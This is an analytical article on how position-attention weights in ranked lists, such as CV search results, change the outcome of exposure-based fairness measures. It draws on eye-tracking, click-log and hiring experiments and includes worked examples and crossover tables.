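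An eye tracker records where a person looks on the screen. The share of people who look at place k is a direct estimate of b(k), and it includes people who look at a result and then do nothing. But the equipment is expensive, so samples tend to be small, and people who know they are being watched may read more carefully than usual. They may also glance at a name without considering the person. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019) add in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* that attention depends on the page design and the task, so a curve from Google searches may not fit a CV database.

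Click logs are much larger, but they mix attention with merit. The first Google result gets about 30 per cent of clicks, according to research that Sapiezynski and colleagues cite, and it is usually also one of the best results. The usual correction assumes that a click needs two things, a reader who looks at the place and a result that appeals to that reader:

P(click on item i at place k) = b(k) × r(i),

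where r(i) is the chance that someone who looks at item i clicks on it. Suppose readers open a particular CV in 12 per cent of searches when it is first and in 3 per cent when it is fourth. The CV's own appeal cancels out, and fourth place has a quarter of the weight of first.

The estimated weight is too low if the system put the CV fourth in searches that the CV suited less well, because part of the drop then comes from r(i). The formula also fails if readers stop once they find someone good, because the attention that fourth place gets then depends on who is in the first three. A more basic problem for outside auditors is that companies rarely share their logs.

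Shuffling the list at random avoids most of this. If a site does so in a sample of searches, the candidates in each place are equally suitable on average, so any difference in clicks between places comes from the place itself. Sapiezynski and colleagues cite an experiment by Keane, O'Brien and Smyth that reversed the order of Google's results. People still clicked mostly near the top, although some moved further down, so much of the first result's advantage comes from being first.

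A full shuffle gives readers worse lists, and readers who notice may look further down than they normally would, which makes the measured curve too flat. Swapping two places per list does less damage but needs many more searches. A high place helps both because more people see it and because people trust the system's order, and shuffling can't separate these two effects. The combined effect is usually the right one to measure when the aim is to find out what a place is worth to a candidate.

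The methods also record different events. At Jobindex, for example, recruiters contacted about one in five of the people whose CVs they viewed. If recruiters are more likely to contact a person they've viewed when that person is near the top, the curve for contacts will be steeper than the curve for views.

### How the assumed curve changes the result

Sapiezynski and colleagues showed how much measured fairness depends on the assumed attention curve by keeping real lists fixed and varying only the curve's steepness. They used a geometric curve, in which each place gets a fixed fraction of the attention of the place above, and compared each group's share of the attention with its share of the list.

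One set of lists came from a dating service, where a script sent the same query from one account 672 times and got 100 profiles each time. White people were in first place in 54 per cent of the lists, although they made up 48 per cent of the profiles shown. Black people were over-represented in the other high places. If attention fell steeply down the list, Black users got too little of it in more lists than everyone else did. If viewers looked at 30 to 45 per cent of the list on average, more lists gave Black users too much attention. Software guessed each person's race from photographs, so the results are weak evidence about this service, but the reversal doesn't depend on the accuracy of those guesses.

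A web search for "medicare reform" produced nearly a one-at-top list. The first result came from a strongly conservative outlet, and nearly all the others came from sites popular with Democrats. The list leaned conservative under a steep curve but liberal when the curve was flat.

The attention curve mattered less for hiring. Sapiezynski and colleagues took 412 lists of at least 100 candidates from an American CV search engine, with gender estimated from first names. For each list, they checked whether any steepness of the curve brought women's share of attention within one standard error of their share of the list. About 92 per cent of the lists passed, and all did when the tolerance was two standard errors. But at every steepness they considered realistic, with readers viewing between 10 and 50 per cent of the list, women were under-represented in more lists than men were. An auditor could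 therefore report that women were under-represented more often without knowing the exact curve.

For short lists they suggest assuming that people read everything, citing the psychologist George Miller's estimate that working memory holds about seven items. But memory capacity is a poor guide to how far someone reads, since a recruiter doesn't need to remember six CVs to look at them. Even when all the candidates are in view, their order can affect who gets chosen.

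### Choosing from ten people on one screen

The best evidence for this comes from *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* by Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020). They recruited 1,079 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to act as employers. Each participant saw three lists of ten candidates, one each for shopping, event staffing and moving help, and picked four people from each list in order of preference. The candidates' records came from TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and every list had three women and seven men.

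Sühr and colleagues compared three orders. TaskRabbit's order put the women in places 4, 7 and 10 in one set of candidates, 6, 8 and 10 in another, and 8, 9 and 10 in the last. The second order was random. The third came from a fair-ranking algorithm that LinkedIn had tested, and it always put the women in places 2, 4 and 6. The candidates were the same in all three orders, so differences between the columns below come from the order.

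| Women's share of choices (%) | TaskRabbit order | Random order | Women in places 2, 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, moving | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 |
| First choice, event staffing | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 |
| First choice, shopping | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| All four choices, moving | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| All four choices, event staffing | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| All four choices, shopping | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 |

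Moving the women up from TaskRabbit's order raised their share of first choices by an average of 12.5 percentage points across the three jobs, but their share of all four choices by only 4. Under logarithmic weights, the same move raises women's share of exposure by 10 points, from about 21 to 31 per cent, which falls between the two results. To match them, the curve must therefore be steeper than the logarithmic one for first choices and flatter for all four, even though the same readers are looking at the same screen.

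The order had much the same effect when Sühr and colleagues swapped the genders, so that three men competed with seven women. The men's share of first choices rose from 16 to 25 per cent on average. Candidates' records also mattered. In the set where the women had the stronger records, moving up raised their share of first choices from 36 per cent in TaskRabbit's order to 56 per cent. In the set where the men had completed far more tasks, the women's share rose from 5 to 14 per cent.

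This is good evidence that position matters, but it doesn't show that one woman at the top does better than several lower down. Every list had three women, and none of the orders was designed to test a single woman in first place. The published regression allows a rough comparison because it estimates how the chance of being chosen falls with rank. It estimates that an otherwise average candidate has a 23 per cent chance of being the employer's first choice when ranked first and a 3 per cent chance when ranked tenth. The chances for places six to ten add up to about 26 per cent, slightly more than for first place alone. When employers choose four people, an average of about 1.5 come from the bottom five places and 0.4 from first place.

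On these figures, the list with many protected candidates lower down does slightly better at ten places when there is one choice, and much better when there are four. The single-choice result is fragile because it depends a lot on the regression model. The model assumes that the odds fall by the same proportion from each place to the next, so it would miss any special advantage of first place. Adding interactions between variables also changes the coefficient for rank from −0.72 to −0.25.

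The experiment also can't be treated as a measurement of attention. All ten candidates fitted on one screen. Participants were told that a computer had ranked the candidates partly by how likely they were to be hired and do the job well, so they had a reason to prefer those ranked higher even if they read every profile. The participants were also not real employers, and the average session took six minutes.

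### Changing how many women are on the shortlist

*What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) varied the number of women in a list and removed the effect of their position. More than 4,900 people on Mechanical Turk each saw eight invented profiles for a job, such as plumber or neurologist, and ranked the four they would recommend to a friend. In the main experiment, two, four or six of the eight profiles were women. A computer assigned the genders and the order at random, so women were as likely to be at the top as at the bottom.

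For ten of the fourteen jobs, people who saw four women and four men chose about as many women as chance would predict. In seven jobs, including plumber and software engineer, the number of women recommended rose in proportion to the number on the shortlist, whether that was two, four or six. The exceptions were jobs where participants had a gender preference. From balanced lists, women got 60 per cent of the recommendations for obstetrician-gynaecologists and 58 per cent for nannies, but 45 per cent for dermatologists.

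So the number of candidates of each gender matters when position is random, although Peng and colleagues had only 100 participants for each job and shortlist type. With a sample that small, they would miss a true ten-point preference for one gender in first choices about half the time, so a finding of no bias is weak evidence that none exists. The study also doesn't show whether two women in places seven and eight do better than one in first place.

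If each additional woman raises the chance that a woman is chosen by about the same amount, the number of women is a good measure of that chance. *If There's Only One Woman in Your Candidate Pool*, a much-quoted article by Johnson, Hekman and Chan (2016), argues that the second woman raises it by far more than the count suggests. The article reports two experiments with students and an analysis of real hiring at one university.

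In the experiments, 144 students judged three equally qualified finalists for athletic director, and 200 students did the same for nurse manager. The first group tended to recommend a Black candidate when two of the three finalists were Black, and a white candidate when two were white. The second group showed the same pattern with men and women. Both results were only narrowly statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Chance would also produce part of this pattern, since two of the three finalists belong to the majority group.

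The university data covered 598 finalists and 174 job offers over three years. The odds of a woman being hired were 79 times as high when a pool had at least two women as when it had one, after adjusting for the numbers of other men and women. A third woman made no further difference. Johnson and colleagues describe the chance of a lone woman being hired from a pool of four as statistically zero, compared with 25 per cent if all four finalists had equal chances.

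An odds ratio of 79 is hard to believe as a general effect. If women got half the offers in pools with two women, a lone woman's chance would be just over 1 per cent. The sample is also smaller than it looks. Pools averaged four finalists, so there were about 150 pools, and only some had four finalists with exactly one woman. If there were twenty such pools and no woman in them got an offer, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, which would be a real disadvantage but well above zero.

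Nobody assigned the women to pools at random, either. A department in a field with many strong female candidates, or one that was already keen to hire a woman, would be more likely both to have two women among its finalists and to hire one of them. Johnson and colleagues say that the work had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and needed replication. They did not study the order of the finalists, so the finding, if it holds, is evidence that the number of women matters, but it doesn't show whether their position does.

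Experiments published a year earlier point the other way. In a study by Wendy Williams and Stephen Ceci, reported by the American public broadcaster WOSU (2015), 873 academics at 371 universities and colleges ranked three invented candidates for a junior post and put the well-qualified woman first 67 per cent of the time. Orzel explains in *Yet More Academic Hiring* that the weaker third candidate was always a man, so she was the only woman in the pool. In a follow-up, *Women have substantial advantage in STEM faculty hiring*, Ceci and Williams (2015) had 158 academics rank two men and one woman and found that the woman's advantage disappeared when a man was more accomplished.

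These academics were rating short descriptions and were not actually hiring, which may have made it easier to choose the woman. Still, she came first two times in three, which would be very unlikely if being the only woman almost ruled a candidate out. A lone woman's chances more likely depend on the field, the strength of her competitors and what the employer already wants.

Official advice has been less cautious. The first recommendation in the Behavioural Insights Team's (2018) guidance for British employers on the gender pay gap was to include several women on shortlists. The British government's *Encourage applications from a range of candidates* (2026) says that more women on shortlists can lead to fairer assessments, and still cites Johnson and colleagues and a 1980 experiment as support. Shortlisting a larger number of qualified women may well be good policy, but this evidence doesn't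 justify building a jump between one woman and two into a fairness measure.

Having more women among the applicants can even discourage an employer from hiring. *Proportional Prejudice*, an article on hiring for technology jobs, reports that employers were less likely to hire anyone when the applicants did not look like the group they expected, and that women were over-represented among applicants for jobs that nobody got. These findings concern everyone who applies, not a ranked shortlist, but neither position weights nor a count of candidates would show whether anyone was hired.

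### When the reader takes in the whole list

Suppose a reader looks at every candidate equally carefully and ignores the order, as when an employer invites everyone on the list to a test. All position weights are then 1, and only the number of protected candidates matters.

Some measures are built on the unstated assumption that people are equally likely to look at every place in the list. *Dissatisfaction Induced by Pairwise Swaps* (Fabris, Silvello and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is true of the standard measures that count how often a candidate stands below a less relevant one from another group. The paper offers a version that lets the user replace the equal probabilities with a curve that falls from the top of the list.

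Even if every candidate on a list gets equal attention, adding women to the list doesn't guarantee that more women will be hired. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, studied a process in which software shortlists equal numbers of men and women and a manager hires whoever she thinks is best. The manager has no gender bias in their main model, and the order of the shortlist doesn't affect her choice.

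The effect of balancing a shortlist on who gets hired depends on how closely the manager's judgement matches the software's. Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply for three jobs, and software picks a shortlist of 20. If it takes the 20 best scores, it might choose 14 men and 6 women. To get 10 of each, it replaces the four lowest-scoring men on the shortlist with the four next-best women, whose scores are lower. If the manager scores everyone exactly as the software did, she hires the same three people from either shortlist. If her judgement is unrelated to the software's, the added women have the same chance as anyone else, and on average half the people she hires are women.

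Parasurama and Ipeirotis tested the idea in simulations based on nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology firms. Equal shortlists did not reliably increase the number of women hired, and in some cases made almost no difference. The effect varied between types of job, mainly because the software's assessments matched the managers' more closely in some than in others. They got better results by choosing candidates whom managers would probably overlook but who could still compete on the managers' criteria.

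Assuming uniform relevance hides this problem, because it treats the three women lower down as being as likely to be hired as anyone else the reader sees. In practice, the reader may share the preferences that ranked them low. A recruiter who values the same keywords as the search engine will pass over the same CVs, even after reading all of them. It is worth checking outcomes by place, as well as views, before giving every place a weight of 1. If recruiters open every CV but contact people at the top far more often, a flat curve matches what they read but overstates the chances of candidates lower down.

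### When the reader is a language model

Places in the list may need different weights even when a language model receives all the CVs in one prompt, because the order may still affect which candidate it selects. The weights need not fall steadily from the top. A model might, for example, favour the first and last CVs over those in the middle, which would help a group at the bottom of the list. The hiring experiments described above used human readers, so their weights can't be carried over to a language model.

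Order effects are easier to measure in a model than in people, because the same shortlist can go through a model hundreds of times. Six CVs have 720 possible orders. Six rotations put every CV in every place once, but they mostly keep the same neighbours together, so random orders are better when there is time to run more of them. If a model picks one candidate from each of 600 random orders and order has no effect, each place should get about 100 selections, give or take 18, so a place with 150 has a clear advantage.

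The same approach works for a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. The tester moves the document containing the answer to each position in the list and records how often the model answers correctly. This measures whether the model uses a document in a given position, while the shortlist test measures which candidate it selects, so testers shouldn't substitute one result for the other.

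The test should use the actual prompt and the usual number of CVs. Some software splits a long list into batches and has the model choose from each, in which case a candidate's place within the batch may matter more than their rank. Companies also replace their models often, and a curve measured on last year's model may not apply to this year's. Repeating 600 runs is a small burden compared with using the wrong weights.

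### From reading rates to position weights

Turning observations into weights takes a few decisions and very little mathematics.

1. Choose the event that benefits a candidate, such as a recruiter opening the CV or making contact. Opening is enough if the requirement is about visibility.
2. For each search, record whether the event happened at each place. Keep the searches in which the reader did nothing.
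3. Calculate the rate for each place. If the event depends on who the candidate is, as contact does, use searches with randomized order or correct for the candidates' appeal.
4. Divide every rate by the rate for first place. The results are the weights b(k).
5. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of whole searches, and see whether the winning list changes.

Suppose a site logs 400 searches that each return six names, and recruiters work down from the top.

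| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches in which the recruiter opened the CV | 360 | 260 | 180 | 120 | 90 | 70 |
| Weight b(k) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The weights for places four to six add up to 0.78, compared with 1 for first place, so the one-at-top list scores higher with these readers. With logarithmic weights, the many-lower list scores higher at six places. Per search, a woman in first place gets 0.90 openings and three women at the bottom get 0.70 between them, a difference of 0.20 (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.31). With only 40 searches and the same rates, the interval would run from −0.15 to 0.55, too wide to tell which list was ahead.

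Resampling has to use whole searches because the places within a list are not independent. A recruiter who opens the sixth CV has usually opened the fourth and fifth too, so treating the three as separate observations makes the result look more certain than it is.

With long lists, many places will have too few observations, and a fitted curve helps. Fabris and colleagues mention logarithmic and exponential curves. The exponential one has the same shape as the geometric curve above and would be roughly 0.72^(k−1) here. Plotting the raw rates before fitting a curve can reveal patterns that a smooth curve misses. Sapiezynski and colleagues cite research in which the last result on a page got more clicks than the one before it, and other work showing sharp drops at page breaks.

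The weight of a place should be the chance that a reader looks at it, which is easy to confuse with the chance that they stop there. If every reader stops after exactly ten names, all ten places should have a weight of 1, but the chance of stopping is 1 at place ten and 0 everywhere else. For the geometric curve, the two chances differ only by a constant factor, so either works as the weight.

Fitting a geometric curve takes only one number, the average number of results people view. In an example from Sapiezynski and colleagues, 16 users view 27 results on average, with a spread of 12. They call the 12 a standard error but use it as a standard deviation in their calculation, which gives an interval of about 21 to 33 results for the average. The curve's parameter λ is 1 divided by the average, so it should lie between 0.03 and 0.048, but the paper prints the upper limit as 0.47.

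That slip is large enough to reverse the comparison. Across the correct interval, the bottom half of a list of 100 has between 1.7 and 5.6 times the weight of first place, so the list with many protected candidates lower down always scores better. A λ of 0.47 describes someone who stops after about two names, and at that value the list with one protected candidate at the top scores better by a wide margin. Converting a fitted parameter back into the number of names read, and comparing that number with what people at the site do, would catch such an error.

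Weights measured on lists of six names should not be applied to lists of fifty, because people may read differently when they expect a longer list. They may also read differently in different kinds of search on the same site, such as filling one post and building a pool of temporary staff, so a separate set of weights for each kind is more useful than an average that fits neither.

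## Measures that compare the exposure of groups

Once a site has position weights, an auditor can add up the exposure that each group gets from a list and compare the two sums. Schumacher and colleagues found that the measures built on this comparison were the only ones to pass both of their thresholds. That result depends on the logarithmic weights in the proof. With other weights, the same measures can favour the list with one protected candidate at the top at every length, or change which list they favour twice as the list gets longer.

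### Exposure difference and exposure ratio

Singh and Joachims originally stated a constraint, not a score. Under it, the average exposure of the candidates in one group has to equal the average exposure in the other. Schumacher and colleagues turned the constraint into two scores for a list. With each group's exposure divided by its size in the whole population, the scores are

exposure difference = exposure of the protected group − exposure of the other group

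exposure ratio = exposure of the protected group / exposure of the other group

Equal treatment gives a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. Lower values mean that the protected group gets less than its due, and higher values mean that the other group does. For the recruiter's six-place lists, with logarithmic weights, the scores in two different databases are:

| Database | List | Difference | Ratio |
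|---|---|---|---|
| 10 women, 10 men | one-at-top | −0.130 | 0.43 |
| 10 women, 10 men | many-lower | −0.096 | 0.55 |
| 10 women, 90 men | one-at-top | 0.074 | 3.9 |
| 10 women, 90 men | many-lower | 0.094 | 5.0 |

The many-lower list scores higher in both databases and on both measures. But in the database with 90 men, both lists already give the average woman far more exposure than the average man, so the higher score is further from equality. Both thresholds depend only on which score is higher, and a higher score means the list is better for the protected group, which does not always make it fairer.

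The distinction matters when someone uses the difference to train a ranking system. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) penalises half the square of the difference between the groups' average exposures, so an excess for women counts as much as a shortfall of the same size. Suppose a site applied that penalty to the two lists, still dividing by population sizes, and women made up a tenth of the population. The penalty would be smaller for the many-lower list at two and four places, and for the one-at-top list from six places on. The plain difference gives exactly the reverse order.

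Software can also differ in whether it divides each group's exposure by the group's size. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020) does not, and writes the exposure ratio as one group's total exposure over the other's. The one-at-top list then has a ratio of 0.43 in both databases and looks unfair to women in both, although women are only a tenth of the population in the second.

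Dividing a group's exposure by the number of its members in the list reversed the order of the recruiter's two lists. If the weights fall from each place to the next, this division favours the one-at-top list at every length, because its protected candidate has an above-average weight, while those in the many-lower list have below-average weights. Singh and Joachims ranked everyone, so they had no reason to distinguish the list from the population. In retrieval, the choice of denominator determines the result, so anyone using a software package should first check which one it uses.

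### Difference or ratio

If two lists have the same length and come from the same population, the difference and the ratio always agree on which is better for the protected group. They behave differently when someone averages scores over many lists.

Schumacher and colleagues show that random orders come out as fair on average under the exposure difference, but not under the exposure ratio. In their example, one woman and one man are ranked at random. The ratio is 1 / 0.63 = 1.58 when the woman is first and 0.63 when the man is first. The average is 1.11, so the random order appears to favour women. The ratio also has no upper limit, so one list with almost no men can dominate an average over hundreds of lists. The difference always lies between −1 and 1.

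Taking the logarithm of the ratio solves the problem in this example because it gives the two values the same size and opposite signs. Raj and Ekstrand list the exposure ratio in this form, with 0 as the fair value.

Neither score can be compared between lists of different lengths. Suppose the whole population is ranked, 30% of the people are women, and all the women are at the bottom. The exposure difference is −0.22 with ten people and −0.16 with twenty, although the women have the worst possible places in both lists. Schumacher and colleagues also found that scores moved towards the fair value as rankings got longer, in rankings of up to 500 people. A site whose lists become longer could therefore report an improvement without treating anyone better.

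### One comparison decides both scores

To see why the two scores agree, let E be the sum of the weights that the protected group holds in a list and W the sum of all the weights in that list, so that the other group holds W − E. Let the population contain P protected people and Q others. The scores are

exposure difference = E/P − (W − E)/Q = E × (1/P + 1/Q) − W/Q

exposure ratio = (Q/P) × E / (W − E)

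The one-at-top list and the many-lower list have the same length, so W is the same for both. They come from the same population, so P and Q are the same too. Only E differs, and both scores rise with E, so the list with the larger E scores higher on both measures, whatever the sizes of the groups.

In the one-at-top list, E is the weight of first place, b(1). In the many-lower list it is the total weight of the bottom half:

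T(N) = b(N + 1) + b(N + 2) + … + b(2N)

So the one-at-top list scores higher when b(1) is larger than T(N), and the many-lower list scores higher when T(N) is larger.

For the exposure difference, Schumacher and colleagues arrive at this same comparison in the proof of their Theorem 8, which covers both fairness thresholds. For the ratio they stop at a more complicated condition. If H is the total weight of the top half, and b(1) = 1, they require

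H ≥ (H + T − 1) × T

for the one-at-top list to do at least as well. Moving everything to one side and factorising gives (H + T) × (1 − T) ≥ 0. The first bracket is always positive, so the condition is again that T is at most 1.

With logarithmic weights, the bottom half has these totals:

| List length 2N | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T(N) | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.17 | 1.39 | 1.60 | 1.79 | 1.97 | 2.15 |

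These totals first exceed first place's weight of 1 in a list of six places, so for these measures a "short" list has at most four. At four places the total is only 0.07 below 1, and a small error in the weights of places three and four would reverse the result.

The many-lower list keeps its lead because T(N) never stops growing. Making the list two places longer takes place N + 1 out of the bottom half and adds places 2N + 1 and 2N + 2. The logarithm falls so slowly that the two new places always have more weight between them than the one that left. (Twice the smaller new weight is more than the lost weight whenever (N + 2)² is more than 2N + 3, which is true for every N.)

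The proof by Schumacher and colleagues contains a small error at the crossover, N = 3. They replace T(N) with a simpler quantity that is always smaller, N / log₂(2N + 2), and state that it is greater than 1 for every N above 2. At N = 3 it is exactly 1. The theorem still holds because T(3) is 1.17.

### How the weights move the crossover

The comparison of b(1) with T(N) works for any position weights, and the table below applies it to several choices. The last two columns show which of the fairness and search thresholds each choice meets. Here, the search version of deepness means that the one-at-top list wins at every length beyond some point.

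| Weight of place k | One-at-top wins at lengths | Many-lower wins at lengths | Fairness thresholds met | Search thresholds met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/log₂(k + 1) | 2 and 4 | 6 and up | both | closeness |
| 1/log₂(k + 1), zero after place 10 | 2, 4, then 14 and up | 6 to 12 | closeness | both |
| 1/log₂(k), with 1 for first place | none (tie at 2) | 4 and up | deepness | closeness |
| 1/k^0.8 | 2 to 10 | 12 and up | both | closeness |
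| 1/k | all | none | closeness | deepness |
| 0.7^(k−1) | all | none | closeness | deepness |
| 0.8^(k−1) | 2, then 12 and up | 4 to 10 | closeness | both |
| 0.9^(k−1) | 2, then 42 and up | 4 to 40 | closeness | both |
| 1 up to place 10, then zero | 20 and up (ties at 2 and 18) | 4 to 16 | neither | both |

Theorem 8 therefore depends as much on the logarithmic weights as on exposure. If a site replaces the logarithm with a geometric curve fitted to its own readers, exposure difference no longer has the deepness threshold given in the theorem.

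Two of the rows use a logarithmic discount. Raj and Ekstrand give the version that divides by log₂(k) and sets the weight of first place to 1, which makes first and second place equally valuable. The lists then tie at two places, so the measure fails the fairness version of closeness. The many-lower list already wins at four places. If a paper mentions only "a logarithmic discount", readers can't tell which row's results apply.

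Cutting the weights off at place 10, as Singh and Joachims describe for search measures, changes nothing for lists of up to ten places. With fourteen places, only three of the seven protected candidates in the many-lower list are in the first ten places, and their weights total 0.91, so the one-at-top list wins.

The last row is the same as counting the protected candidates in the top ten. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* cites exposure as the right unit for judging shortlists, but it proposes tests based on who is in the top K, which give tenth place as much value as first.

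#### Weights that fall as a power of the rank

With weights of 1/k, T(N) stays below the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so the one-at-top list always wins. With flatter weights of 1/k^s, where s is below 1, the many-lower list can win. It does so in lists of at least four places at s = 0.5, twelve at s = 0.8 and 62 at s = 0.9. The curves for s = 0.8, 0.9 and 1 look much alike on a graph, with tenth-place weights of 0.16, 0.13 and 0.10. An auditor who fits such a curve to a few hundred searches may be unable to tell these values of s apart, and should then report a range of crossover lengths and state whether there may be no crossover at all.

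#### Weights that fall by a fixed fraction

With geometric weights p^(k−1), the bottom half's total is pᴺ(1 − pᴺ) / (1 − p). This is at most a quarter of 1/(1 − p), the average number of names read in a long list. First place has a weight of 1, so the many-lower list can exceed it only if readers look at more than four names on average. Because N must be a whole number, the exact limit is slightly higher, at p = 0.755 or about 4.1 names.

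At p = 0.8 the reader looks at five names on average. The bottom half is worth 0.80 times as much as first place in a list of two, 1.15 times in a list of four, 1.10 times in a list of ten and 0.97 times in a list of twelve. At p = 0.9 the reader looks at ten names on average. The many-lower list then has its largest lead at fourteen places, where the bottom half is worth 2.5 times as much as first place, and it stays ahead up to forty places. The same list wins under p = 0.9 and under the logarithm, except at four places and beyond forty.

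These settings are easy to get wrong. In Raj and Ekstrand's table of weights, the same letter is the probability of stopping in the geometric formula and the probability of continuing in the rank-biased precision formula. Someone who enters 0.8 as the probability of stopping is modeling a reader who looks at 1.25 names on average, and the one-at-top list then wins at every length.

Their table also includes a cascade model, in which the chance of reading on depends on the candidates already seen. If all candidates are equally suitable, this becomes a geometric curve too. Suppose a recruiter has a 90 per cent chance of being patient enough to read another name, and a separate 20 per cent chance of stopping because the current candidate is good enough. Then p is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the one-at-top list always wins. If the chance of being satisfied is 10 per cent instead, p is 0.81 and the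 many-lower list wins from four to twelve places. How easily a recruiter is satisfied can therefore matter as much as how patient they are.

### When candidates are not equally relevant

A one-at-top list will often contain the best protected candidate in the database. A many-lower list of 50 places needs 25 protected candidates, and some will probably suit the job less well. Assuming uniform relevance leaves this out, and exposure difference and ratio don't include relevance at all.

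Singh and Joachims propose two ways to account for relevance. Both use the average relevance of each group, which Schumacher and colleagues calculate over the whole population.

#### Disparate treatment

The idea behind disparate treatment is that a group's exposure should be proportional to its average relevance. The measure divides each group's exposure by that average and then compares the results:

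disparate treatment difference = exposure of the protected group / its average relevance − exposure of the other group / its average relevance

disparate treatment ratio = the first of these two quotients divided by the second

Zehlike and colleagues describe the principle as giving items only as much exposure as they "deserve". If every item has a relevance of 1, the two measures equal exposure difference and exposure ratio.

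The direction of the ratio varies between papers. In the example with three men ranked above three slightly less relevant women, Singh and Joachims report a ratio of 1.75 because they put the men's quotient on top. Schumacher and colleagues put the protected group on top, which would give 0.57 for the same list. (The published figure matches relevance scores that run from 0.82 down to 0.77. The text beside it gives scores 0.01 lower.)

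These measures also go by different names. Raj and Ekstrand argue that exposure is an impact, not a treatment, because it happens to candidates as a result of the system. They therefore call the disparate treatment ratio the "exposed utility ratio" and the disparate impact ratio, described below, the "realized utility ratio". The formulas differ only in details of averaging, but a search for one name will miss papers that use the other.

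Dividing by average relevance doesn't change which of the two lists scores better. The averages are taken over the population, so they are the same for both lists, and only the protected group's sum of weights differs. With logarithmic weights, the crossover stays at six places even if the many protected candidates lower down are barely suitable.

This happens because the measure doesn't depend on which members of a group get the exposure. Suppose the three women in places four to six have relevance scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Reversing their order hurts the most relevant woman and helps the least relevant, but leaves both disparate treatment scores unchanged. Schumacher and colleagues prove that the same holds for any swap within a group. A system could therefore meet its target by giving the women's exposure to the least suitable women, which serves neither the recruiter nor the more suitable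 women.

Some targets are also impossible to reach. If all six people have to appear, the men's average exposure can be at most 1.82 times the women's, which happens when the three men are ranked above the three women. If the men were twice as relevant on average, even this order would give the women more exposure than the formula prescribes. Singh and Joachims point out that adding candidates to the ranking can widen the range of possible ratios.

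A one-sided rule avoids this difficulty. In a later method by Singh and Joachims, which Zehlike and colleagues describe, the less relevant group may get more exposure per unit of relevance than the more relevant group, but not less. With relevance scores of 1 for the men and 0.5 for the women, the men in the top three places get 0.71 per unit and the women get 0.78, so the ranking passes.

#### Disparate impact

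Disparate impact replaces exposure with expected clicks. Singh and Joachims assume that the chance of a click is the chance that someone looks at the candidate's place times the candidate's relevance. A group's click-through term is the sum of weight times relevance over its members in the list, divided by the group's size in the population. The disparate impact difference and ratio divide this term by the group's average relevance, then compare the groups as before.

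Now it matters who is on the list. Suppose the woman at the top of the one-at-top list has a relevance of 1, and so do all the men, but the women in the many-lower list have a relevance of 0.5. The women's click-through terms, before dividing by the size of the group, are

- one-at-top list: 1 × b(1) = 1
- many-lower list: 0.5 × T(N)

The many-lower list scores better only when T(N) is more than 2. With logarithmic weights, T is 1.97 at fourteen places and 2.15 at sixteen, so the crossover moves from 6 places to 16. The crossover is at 8 places if the women lower down have 80 per cent of the top woman's relevance, and at 40 if they have a quarter of it.

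These lengths compare only the women's own clicks. The disparate impact difference also subtracts a term for the men, and here the sizes of the groups no longer cancel. To see why, suppose that the average relevance is 1 for men and very close to 0.5 for women in the population, so that the woman at the top is a rare exception. Multiplying both scores by the number of women, P, and writing Q for the number of men, gives

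- one-at-top list: 2 × 1 − (P/Q) × (W − 1)
- many-lower list: 2 × 0.5 × T − (P/Q) × (W − T)

The one-at-top list scores higher when 2 − T is more than (P/Q) × (T − 1). If s is the share of women in the population, so that P/Q is s / (1 − s), this simplifies to

T(N) < 2 − s

The crossover then depends on how many women there are in the database:

| Women's share of the population | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
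|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length from which many-lower wins | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Under uniform relevance, the exposure that the men lose in a list equals the exposure that the women gain, so the same quantity decides both parts of the score. Here, when exposure moves from the men to less relevant women, the men lose more clicks than the women gain. The relative size of the groups determines how much that loss and that gain each count.

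The disparate impact ratio gives a different result. Here the group sizes do cancel, but the total weight of the list, W, does not, and the one-at-top list wins when T is less than 2W / (W + 1). With ten places, T is 1.60 and the limit is 1.64, so the one-at-top list wins. With twelve places, T is 1.79 and the limit is 1.67, so the many-lower list wins, as it does for all longer lists, whatever the share of women.

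The difference and the ratio can therefore disagree about the same two lists. With ten places and equal numbers of men and women, the many-lower list has a better impact difference than the one-at-top list but a worse impact ratio. An organisation that expects unequal relevance should say which measure it will use before it sees the results.

#### The scale and quality of the relevance scores

All four of these measures depend on where the relevance scale starts. Suppose three women rank below three men, with an average relevance of 0.1 for the women and 0.2 for the men. The disparate treatment ratio, with the women in the numerator, is 1.10, so the women seem to get slightly more exposure relative to their relevance than the men do. Adding 0.5 to everyone's relevance doesn't change the order or the gaps between candidates, but the ratio falls to 0.64, and the list now seems unfair to women.

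Schumacher and colleagues saw this in real data from a 2021 competition that ranked Wikipedia articles by how much editing they needed. They added a constant to all the relevance scores for five queries. For two of the queries, all four measures moved from favouring the protected group to disadvantaging it. Common ways of standardising scores also add or subtract a constant, so Schumacher and colleagues recommend using the original scores.

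The shift can also move the crossover under disparate impact. Adding 1 to relevance scores of 1 and 0.5 makes them 2 and 1.5, so the lower women go from half of the top woman's relevance to three quarters. If only the women's click-through terms are compared, the many-lower list then comes out ahead from eight places instead of sixteen. A scale with a true zero, such as the probability that an employer would want to interview the candidate, makes this kind of accident less likely.

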